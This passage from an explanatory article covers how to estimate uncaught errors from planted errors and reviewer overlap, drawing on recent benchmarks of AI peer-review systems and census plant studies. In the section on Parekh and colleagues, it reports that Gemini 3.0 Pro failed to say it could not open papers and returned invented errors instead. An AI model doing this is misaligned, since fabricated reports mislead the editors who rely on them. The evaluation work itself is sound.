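The best system's miss rate has a 95% interval of about 20% to 39%, so small differences between adjacent systems in the table mean little. Systems that commented more also tended to find more planted errors. Litvak didn't check how many of the comments that matched no planted error were false alarms. Some must have been right, because the papers also had flaws that weren't planted.

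Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 errors, far more than the best one alone. But an editor who wanted all 93 would have to read about 3,600 comments, or 360 per paper, many of them duplicates or possibly wrong.

### The seven errors that every system missed

All seven remaining errors were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about pre-registration (publishing a study's plan before running it) and about having reported every measure, and no system flagged their absence. Without those statements, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

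If the systems missed errors independently, the chance that all eleven would miss a particular error would be the product of their miss rates:

0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.41 × 0.43 × 0.44 × 0.48 × 0.58 × 0.64 × 0.70 ≈ 0.00015

If the systems missed errors independently, the expected number missed by every system would be about 0.015 out of 100, but the actual number was seven. Anyone who assumed independence and estimated the total from the systems' overlaps would have concluded that the systems had found every error.

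The eleven systems are not really eleven separate reviewers, though. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 each appear twice with different settings, and when Litvak ran the same model three times, the extra runs found nothing new. Keeping only the best system from each of the five companies gives 0.29 × 0.40 × 0.58 × 0.43 × 0.70, or about 0.02, which predicts two errors missed by all five. Those five missed at least seven, which would happen by chance only about once in 200 tries. Close relatives in the table therefore explain much of the discrepancy but probably not all of it. (The two commercial tools may also run on the other companies' models.)

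In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on six models from six companies. They planted errors in papers from eight fields, and each model reviewed 24 of the papers using the same open-source program, OpenAIReview. GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71.6%. If the models' misses were independent, all six would have missed the same error only 0.7% of the time, but they all missed 16.7% of the errors.

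Some of the planted errors that every model missed may not have been errors. When Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand, two were harmless and five were ambiguous. Together these made up 17.5% of the sample, about the same as the share that every model missed. If GPT-5.5 found none of the doubtful ones, it found 71.6 / 82.5, or 87%, of the valid errors. Litvak didn't check all of his errors by hand either, and a competent reviewer might say nothing about a missing pre-registration statement, since many sound studies have none. The independence test shows that some planted errors were much harder to catch than others, but people still have to judge whether the hardest ones deserved a complaint.

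### Four types of error and three levels of severity

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) had AI models plant 357 errors in 30 preprints (papers posted online before peer review), half about astrophysics and half about machine learning. There were four types of error. Citation errors misreport what another paper found, numerical errors make numbers in the paper disagree, mathematical errors make an equation wrong, and general errors range from typos to contradictions between the abstract and the rest of the paper. Each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions.

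Twelve AI reviewers read the papers. The table gives average detection rates, leaving out two small models that found almost nothing.

| Type of error | Astrophysics: subtle / clear / blatant | Machine learning: subtle / clear / blatant |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9% / 13% / 24% | 22% / 31% / 52% |
| Numbers | 54% / 59% / 72% | 57% / 70% / 71% |
| Mathematics | 47% / 40% / 59% | 55% / 59% / 64% |
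| General | 54% / 41% / 69% | 71% / 45% / 81% |

In astrophysics, the reviewers missed three quarters of even the blatant citation errors. A reviewer can often catch a wrong number by comparing two passages in the same paper, but can't recognise a false citation without reading or remembering the cited paper. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, downloads the cited papers. It found 47% of the astrophysics citation errors, and no other system found more than 27%. In machine learning, where the models seem to recall the literature better, the best of the other systems did about as well as Skepthical without downloading anything.

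The severity labels did not always match how hard the errors were to find. Reviewers found the subtle general errors more often than the clear ones, because the subtle ones were things like repeated words, which are easy to spot. The clear ones included references to evidence that appeared nowhere in the paper.

The model and instructions made a large difference. In the next table, the short prompt is a single sentence asking for a referee's report, and the long one contains nearly 6,000 words of instructions taken from Skepthical. The last column gives the share of complaints about clean copies that were false alarms.

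| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics / machine learning | False complaints, astrophysics / machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 61% / 64% | 9% / 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 37% / 44% | 1% / 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 12% / 11% | 7% / 4% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61% / 81% | 3% / 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53% / 72% | 5% / 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37% / 51% | 6% / 23% |
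| Skepthical | 71% / 77% | 3% / 4% |

With the same short prompt, the three leading models' detection rates were about 50 percentage points apart in both fields. The long prompt helped the weaker models most. Much of this gain came from telling the models what to look for, since a 471-word prompt that named the four types of error, with brief examples, usually achieved most of it. Because Zubeldia and colleagues had planted these same four types, the higher rates may overstate how well the models would find other kinds of error, as in the earlier example of developers told to look for security flaws.

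Half of all the false alarms concerned mathematics. The leading systems' complaints about mathematics were false 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% of the time in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues used computer calculations to check complaints about numbers and mathematics, and AI judges to check those about citations and general problems. The judges often disagreed about the general problems, and no person checked any of these decisions. The detection rates are better supported, because one of the researchers checked 132 decisions on one paper without knowing the AI judges' answers and agreed with 127 of them. In the other five, the judges had counted an error as found and the researcher disagreed, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

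These results also allow a test of capture–recapture on AI reviewers, because the number of planted errors is known. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 125 of the 177 errors, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, found 108 with the long prompt. The correlation between their results was 0.27, which implies that both found about 87 of the same errors. The two-reviewer formula then gives 125 × 108 / 87, or about 155 errors in total. That estimate leaves about 9 errors that neither system found, but the actual number was about 31.

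For citation errors alone, the correlation was only 0.04, perhaps because Skepthical read the cited papers and Claude Code never did. The formula gives 42 citation errors, close to the true 45. The overlap between two AI reviewers that work differently can therefore give a good estimate for one type of error and a poor one for all types combined.

### Tests with much lower scores

Models in other recent tests found far fewer planted errors, at least partly because they were weaker. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, two older models that anyone can download. They found 12.1% of 145 planted errors when asked for ordinary reviews of AI conference submissions. Telling them to compare the paper's numbers, tables and figures raised this to 22.2%. Alharbi had kept evidence against each error in the manuscript, so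 faulty planting probably doesn't explain the misses. The models found fewer errors when they were given the papers' figures as well as the text.

Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) tested reviewing systems on 115 papers, each with one planted logical error. Their own system, *ProReviewer*, uses a small model and reported 27% of the errors. The best competitor reported 21% with a model about 50 times as large. ProReviewer recorded some of the other errors in its working log but left them out of the final review. Human reviewers may also leave out errors they have noticed, but an AI system's log lets researchers see when this happens.

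*When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro missed nearly all the errors when it had to check many papers. Each paper contained a typo, a reversed claim and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir". The model found 3 of 6 errors in single papers and 18 of 30 in small batches, but only 4 of 144 in what the study calls large batches.

Batch size may not be the cause, since the small batches had three and seven papers and the large ones had only eight. In every case, the model had to fetch the papers from web addresses, and Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that it may have failed to open them. More important for anyone using such a system, the model didn't report a problem and instead returned well-formatted lists of invented errors, including a "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of the papers. Searching each paper for the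 quoted words would have shown that these errors were invented.

### Errors that authors really made

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a test built from 91 errors in 83 published papers and preprints. The papers' authors had acknowledged each error, 59 through a correction and 32 through a retraction. OpenAI's o3 found the most errors, 21.1%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.1%.

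The detection rate depended heavily on the type of error. In four attempts, o3 found 63% of the mistakes in equations and proofs at least once, but none of the duplicated images, which made up 27 of the 91 errors. GPT-4.1 found 44% of the duplicated images in four attempts.

Only 6.1% of o3's complaints matched an error on the list. Son and colleagues counted the rest as false alarms because they thought it very unlikely that the papers had other errors. *To Err Is Human* gives reason to doubt this. Its GPT-5-based checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper across 2,500 published AI papers. When people examined 316 of its reports, they confirmed 83%.

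In the same study, the checker caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes, which is enough for a seeding estimate. If 83% of its reports are right in general, it finds about 3.9 real mistakes per paper. Dividing by 0.6 gives an estimated total of about 6.5 per paper, of which it misses about 2.6. This assumes that planted and natural mistakes are equally easy to find. If the checker is only half as likely to find a natural mistake as a planted one, the total is about 13. The 83% may also be too high or too low for ordinary papers, because people checked only papers in which the checker had reported something potentially serious.

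Asking a model whether a paper contains any error is much less informative. According to *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), GPT-OSS 120B flagged over 90% of the articles from six of eight journals as containing "clear errors", and Gemma 3 27B flagged almost every article. Many of those articles may well contain an error, but flagging nearly all of them doesn't help an editor decide which ones to check.

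Newer models do better on SPOT, but how much better is unclear. Jayaram and colleagues used 29 of its errors, all in the equations and proofs of mathematics and computer science papers. A single review by Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of them, and PAT, which divides the paper into sections and runs the model many times, found 90%. They compare these results with o3's 21%, but that figure covers all 91 errors, including the duplicated images. Their scoring was also more lenient, accepting any description logically equivalent to the known error. The papers had also been public for longer, so newer models might have learned about some of the errors in training.

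With only 29 errors, the 95% intervals are about 36% to 74% for the single review and 73% to 98% for PAT. Jayaram and colleagues don't give a false alarm rate for this test. In surveys of authors who had used PAT, 56% at one conference and 65% at the other described its feedback as mostly or entirely factual.

### Comparing planted and natural errors

The table shows the best results from each test, apart from those of Parekh and colleagues.

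| Test | AI system | Errors | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | GPT-5.5 | 100 planted, psychology | 71% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview | Planted, eight fields | 72% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Skepthical (astrophysics), GPT-5.5 (machine learning) | 357 planted | 71%, 81% |
| *To Err Is Human* | GPT-5 checker | 90 planted, AI papers | 60% |
| Fang and colleagues | ProReviewer | 115 planted, logic | 27% |
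| Alharbi | Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large | 145 planted, AI papers | 22% |
| Son and colleagues | o3 | 91 natural, ten fields | 21% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | PAT with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29 natural, equations and proofs | 90% |

The detection rates from Litvak, SPOT and PAT don't show how much easier or harder planted errors are to find than natural ones. Litvak's 71% for planted errors is more than three times SPOT's 21% for natural errors, but it is lower than PAT's 90%, which is also for natural errors. Litvak's test differed from SPOT in other ways too. It used GPT-5.5, a much newer model than o3, on psychology papers, which contain no proofs, and Litvak planted no duplicated images.

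Researchers have tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on both kinds of error, so it offers a slightly better comparison. It found 55% of the natural errors in equations and proofs. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, it found 2% of the planted mathematical errors in astrophysics and 11% in machine learning with the short prompt. With the long prompt, it found 45% and 62%. Depending on the prompt, the same model can therefore look far worse at finding planted errors than natural ones, or about equally good at both.

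The way researchers collect natural errors also affects the comparison. Authors missed all of the errors in SPOT, and journal reviewers missed many of them, so the easiest errors are probably absent. The hardest are probably absent too, because SPOT includes only errors that somebody later found. An AI reviewer's miss rate on SPOT could therefore be higher or lower than its miss rate on all the errors in a new manuscript.

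OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released new models since these tests, and published results on how well the newer models detect errors in papers are hard to find. Litvak points out that companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, and that the two commercial tools he tested don't disclose a version. Even a test of the right model can therefore go out of date without anyone noticing, so a journal that relies on such a tool would need to repeat the test regularly, with new papers and new errors.

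## Correcting estimates when planted and natural errors differ

If planted and natural errors are not equally easy to find on average, the seeding estimate is biased, and planting more errors of the same kind doesn't reduce the bias. Six methods can reduce it or show how large it could be, but each depends on extra information that may be wrong.

### Weighting by type

One common cause of bias is that the planted errors are a different mix of types from the natural ones. The remedy, which the 1977 Air Force report used for levels of difficulty, is to apply the seeding formula to each type separately and add up the results. With n(i) for the natural errors of type i that reviewers find, and d(i) for their detection rate on planted errors of that type:

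N ≈ n(1)/d(1) + n(2)/d(2) + …

The table uses the rates that Zubeldia and colleagues measured for their AI reviewer Skepthical on astrophysics papers. The natural errors are invented.

| Type | Planted errors found | Natural errors | Natural errors found, on average | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 46.7% | 60 | 28.0 | 60 |
| Numbers | 80.0% | 10 | 8.0 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 73.8% | 10 | 7.4 | 10 |
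| General | 82.2% | 20 | 16.4 | 20 |
| All | 71% | 100 | 59.8 | 100 |

Skepthical's 71% detection rate is for an equal mix of the four error types. On the natural mix, where most errors are in citations, it finds only about 60%. Ignoring the types gives an estimate of 59.8 / 0.71, or about 85 errors, while weighting by type gives 100. This method doesn't require knowing the natural mix beforehand, because the weighted estimate also gives the mix.

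Litvak suggests using this method to find out which errors are common in real papers. If systems catch 10% of the planted errors of some type, there are probably ten times as many natural errors of that type as the systems report. He doubts that this would work yet, because the systems all miss some types of error entirely, so the method can't estimate how common those are. Very low catch rates are nearly as bad. At a rate of 5%, each reported error counts as 20, so one false alarm adds 20 errors to the estimated total.

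Splitting the errors by type also leaves fewer planted errors for estimating each detection rate. The 95% interval for Skepthical's detection rate for citation errors, based on 45 planted errors, is about 34% to 60%, so finding 28 natural citation errors could mean there are 47 to 83 in total.

Statisticians who count people have the same difficulty. In 1990, the US Census Bureau sent people dressed as homeless people, called plants, to sites in five cities to see how many its staff would count in one night. Wang, Lysy and Béliveau (2024), in *Plant-Capture Methods for Estimating Population Size from Uncertain Plant Captures*, propose dividing such sites into easy and hard ones and estimating each class separately. They simulated counts that found 90% of people at easy sites and 40% at hard ones. With 100 plants among 1,500 people, the average estimate was 1,510. With 30 plants among 300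 people, it was 313, but the typical 95% interval was 358 people wide. They recommend the method only when there are enough plants in every class.

Weighting by type doesn't help if natural errors are harder to find than planted ones of the same type. In astrophysics, the AI reviewers' average detection rate for citation errors is about 15% when subtle, clear and blatant errors are planted in equal numbers, but the reviewers found only 9% of the subtle ones. If all the natural citation errors were subtle, the estimate for citations would be only about 57% of the true number.

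Adjusting for the mix of errors can leave much of the difference in detection rates between two fields. With the long prompt, three leading models found 16.7% of planted citation errors in astrophysics papers and 47.4% in machine learning papers. Errors that are obvious to anyone who knows the field, such as crediting a well-known method to the wrong paper, made up 14 of the 45 in machine learning but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues calculated that with the astrophysics mix, the models would still have found 39.6% of the machine learning errors, so the mix explains only about a quarter of the difference. The rest arises because the models found a larger share of every kind of error in machine learning, which no weighting can correct.

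### Reporting a range of totals

Someone who can't measure the detectability ratio can still divide the estimate by several plausible values of it:

N ≈ (n × S/s) / detectability ratio

In the running example, reviewers found 40 natural errors and 16 of 20 planted ones, which gave an estimate of 50 natural errors in total. If reviewers detect natural errors at between 0.6 and 1.1 times the rate for planted ones, the total is between 45 and 83, so between 5 and 43 errors remain. Also allowing for chance in the 16 out of 20 raises the upper end of the total to about 118.

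A range this wide may still be enough for a decision. Suppose the team will release the program if at most 15 errors remain, which means a total of at most 55. That requires a ratio of at least 50/55, or 0.91, so the team only has to judge whether the true ratio could be lower. Direct comparisons of the two kinds of error are somewhat reassuring, with ratios of about 1.03 for the tests of Space and 0.96 for Mahmud's chip designs. But somebody had already found the natural errors used in both comparisons, so lower ratios are plausible. The team should choose its limits before seeing the estimate, to avoid the temptation to pick limits that allow the release.

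A range can also allow for doubt about whether reviewers found a planted error, for example when a comment is too vague to match to one. The census had this problem because its staff counted some people from a distance. Of the 94 plants in New York, 59 had been interviewed or were sure that someone had counted them, 22 were sure that nobody had, and 13 didn't know. The staff counted 1,240 people, including plants. The simple formula gives about 1,525 homeless people if all 13 were counted and about 1,882 if none were.

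Wang and colleagues object that two extremes can't be combined into a single estimate with a margin of error. They assume instead that, among plants who weren't interviewed, the unsure ones were counted as often as the others. This gives an estimate of 1,709, with a 95% range of 1,494 to 2,056. The assumption can't be tested, and they point out that it would fail if the unsure plants were mostly people sleeping out of sight.

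The range also depends on the assumption that plants and homeless people were equally easy to count, although the plants were told to stay in the open where the staff could see them. If the detectability ratio was 0.8, the estimate rises to about 2,140, above the top of the range. Accounting carefully for one source of doubt can therefore make an estimate look more certain than it is.

### Testing capture–recapture on planted errors

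When two reviewers check work that contains planted errors, the overlap formula can be applied to the planted errors alone. Their true number is known, so the result shows how far the formula falls short. The correction factor is:

number planted / overlap estimate of the number planted

For Skepthical and Claude Code, the overlap formula estimated about 155 planted astrophysics errors when there were actually 177, so the correction factor is 177/155, or about 1.14. Suppose Skepthical also found 50 natural errors and Claude Code found 40, including 30 that both found. The formula estimates 67 natural errors in total, and multiplying by the correction factor raises this to 76. Since the two systems found 60 different natural errors, the estimated number remaining rises from 7 to 16.

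This correction can work even if planted errors are much easier to find. In the earlier example of 50 easy and 50 hard flaws, with detection chances of 90% and 10%, the overlap formula gave 61. If those flaws are planted errors, the correction factor is 100/61. Suppose there are also 100 natural errors, each half as likely to be found, with chances of 45% and 5%. Each reviewer finds 25 of them, and they share about 10. The overlap formula gives 61 for these too, and the factor corrects it to 100. The seeding formula gives 25 / 0.5 = 50. Halving every detection probability halves the seeding estimate, but it doesn't change the relative differences between those probabilities, which bias the overlap estimate.

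The correction fails if natural errors vary more than planted ones in how hard they are to find. If there were another 100 natural errors that neither reviewer could find, the corrected estimate would still be 100 instead of the true total of 200.

Applying the overlap formula to each type of error separately can reduce the need for a correction. For Skepthical and Claude Code, the formula estimated 42 citation errors, when there were 45. Their results were just as weakly correlated for number errors, where the estimate was about 45 of 45. For the other two types combined, it was about 78 of 87. The total is about 165 of 177, which removes nearly half of the shortfall from applying the formula to all types together.

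### Learning from errors that surface later

After a program's release, its users report some of the errors that reviewers missed. If u errors surface and they are a share q of all the missed ones, the natural detection rate was:

n / (n + u/q)

Dividing this by the planted detection rate gives the detectability ratio, which the team can use on its next program. Suppose users of the program in the running example report 12 more errors over two years, and the same reviewers find 30 natural errors and again 80% of the planted ones in the next program.

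| Share of missed errors that surface | Missed in the first program | Natural errors found | Detectability ratio | Estimated total in the next program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 77% | 0.96 | 39 |
| 50% | 24 | 63% | 0.78 | 48 |
| 25% | 48 | 45% | 0.57 | 66 |

The first row assumes that every missed error has surfaced, which is too optimistic. Lloyd and colleagues note that some faults always remain, and cite Mills for a typical figure of 1 to 10 faults per thousand lines of released software. A program of 10,000 lines would then have 10 to 100 remaining faults, a range too wide to narrow down the share of missed errors that surfaces.

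A team could measure that share by leaving some harmless known errors in place and counting how many users report. If users report half, the second row may be about right. But users may not bother to report harmless errors, which would make the measured share too low. Errors that reviewers found are also probably more noticeable than the ones they missed, which would make it too high. The team can't tell which bias is larger.

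Calibration also assumes that the next program resembles the last one. Lloyd and colleagues suggest reusing earlier estimates because they see no reason for the rate at which tests find faults to change between testing cycles. A constant rate is doubtful if each cycle removes the easiest faults, as Farr warned, or if the reviewer is an AI model that its developer has since updated.

### Re-examining accepted work

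A more direct method is to take a random sample of the items that reviewers accepted and check them again with a slower and stronger method. If reviewers accepted A items and the second check finds errors in x of a sample of n:

accepted items with errors ≈ A × x/n

Checking a sample of accepted answers can estimate how many errors reviewers missed without using planted errors. Suppose reviewers have accepted 10,000 AI answers, and a specialist spends an hour on each of 300 of them and finds that 6 are wrong. That is 2%, which suggests about 200 wrong answers in all. The exact 95% interval is 0.7% to 4.3%, or about 74 to 430 wrong answers. Narrowing the margin to ±20% of the estimate would mean checking about 3,200 of the 10,000 answers.

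If the specialist finds no errors, the error rate could still be above zero. When a share p of the items is wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the usual rule is to take 3/n as the 95% upper limit on the rate when a sample of n has no errors. For 300 answers the limit is 1%, so 100 of the 10,000 answers could still be wrong.

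The specialist will miss some errors too. If they catch only 70% of the wrong answers in the sample, the estimate rises from 200 to 286, and the upper limit after finding none rises from 1% to about 1.4%. The 70% has to apply to errors that the first reviewers missed, which are usually harder to catch than average. Planting errors before the first review and testing the specialist on the ones that got through would help. Neither check would count an error that nobody could recognise.

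False alarms matter more here than in the first review because so few of the accepted answers are wrong. If the specialist wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers, about 3 of the 6 apparent errors are false alarms, so someone should check each apparent error.

### Planting as rarely as natural errors occur

Planting about as rarely as natural errors occur avoids most of the bias that comes from making errors more common. The cost is that reviewers must check many more items:

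items to review = planted errors needed / planting frequency

The table shows how many items reviewers must check to estimate the total within 10%, counting only the uncertainty in the share of planted errors found.

| Planting frequency | Reviewers find 80% | Reviewers find 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 items | 960 | 3,840 |
| 1 in 100 items | 9,600 | 38,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 items | 96,000 | 384,000 |

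A small, slow test can still be more accurate than a fast one. In the earlier example, frequent planting gave a miss rate of 19% when the rate in ordinary work was 31%. That gap of 12 percentage points remains however many errors the company plants. With rare planting, the typical chance error falls to 12 points after 15 planted errors and keeps shrinking as more are planted. At one planted error per 100 items, planting 15 takes about 1,500 items.

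Several errors planted in one long document may also affect one another. Zubeldia and colleagues put four errors in each copy of a paper. Giving each error its own copy would have required 12 copies per paper instead of 3. They estimated that doing this for only five papers would have cost about as much as their whole astrophysics test. Instead, they checked whether blatant errors distracted the AI reviewers from the others. The reviewers found 45% of errors when the most severe of the other three was blatant and 50% when it was clear. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 12 points lower to 1 point higher, so the difference could be due to chance. Every altered copy had four errors, so the comparison can't show how the reviewers would do with only one.

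### Combining the evidence

If planted errors and errors found by another reviewer are equally easy to find, they can be combined as known errors, as Lloyd and colleagues do for automatic tests. In the earlier example, reviewer A found 30 errors, B found 24, and they shared 18. Suppose B also found 16 of 20 planted errors. B has then found 34 of 50 known errors, or 68%, which gives an estimated total of 24 / 0.68, or about 35 natural errors. This estimate is too low, because the reviewers have already found 36 different ones.

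B found 80% of the planted errors but only 60% of the natural errors that A found. If the errors A found are no harder than average for B, which is usual unless the reviewers specialise, B finds at most about 60% of all natural errors. Ignoring chance variation, B's detectability ratio is at most 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The seeding estimate from B's results is 24 / 0.8 = 30, and dividing it by 0.75 gives a lower limit of 40 on the total. Using both methods together can therefore reveal that the planted errors are too easy to find, which neither method can reveal alone.

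Yip and colleagues extended their estimator to cases where the ratio is unknown. Bayesian statistics offers a more general approach, in which an analyst gives each possible value of an unknown a probability and updates it as evidence arrives. In *Bayesian Graphical Models for Discrete Data*, Madigan and York (1993) apply one such framework to estimating populations, double sampling and predicting errors in databases. They also average over several models, because relying on a single model understates the uncertainty.

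In the running example, suppose the team thinks that ratios of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 are equally likely. All three fit the review results equally well, so the team needs other evidence to choose between them. It fully re-examines a randomly chosen tenth of the program and finds 4 errors that the reviewers missed.

| Detectability ratio | Errors remaining | Expected in a tenth of the program | Probability before | Probability after finding 4 |
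|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 1.0 | 33% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 23 | 2.3 | 33% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 43 | 4.3 | 33% | 61% |

The average estimate of remaining errors rises from 25 to about 35. This calculation assumes that the missed errors are scattered evenly and that the second check finds everything.

With little data, the result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. In Chicago, where the census had only 13 plants, Wang and colleagues estimated 37 homeless people with a Bayesian method and 54 with a standard one. In New York, with 94 plants, the two methods gave 1,709 and 1,688.

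| Repair | What it needs | Bias it removes | Bias it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by type | Enough planted errors of every type | Differences in the mix of types | Types that nobody catches, and differences in difficulty within a type |
| Range of totals | Limits for the detectability ratio, with reasons for them | None, but it shows how much the bias could matter | Any ratio outside the limits |
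| Testing capture–recapture on planted errors | Two independent reviewers of the same planted errors | The overlap formula's error, if natural errors vary in difficulty as planted ones do | Natural errors that neither reviewer could find |
| Later discoveries | Records of past reviews, and the share of missed errors that surface | The average difference in difficulty, for similar work | Changes in the reviewers or the work, and a wrong guess about errors that never surface |
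| Re-examining accepted work | A random sample and a stronger method | Any bias that comes from using planted errors | Errors that the stronger method also misses |
| Rare planting | Many more reviewed items | Changes in reviewers' behaviour caused by frequent errors | Differences in type and difficulty |
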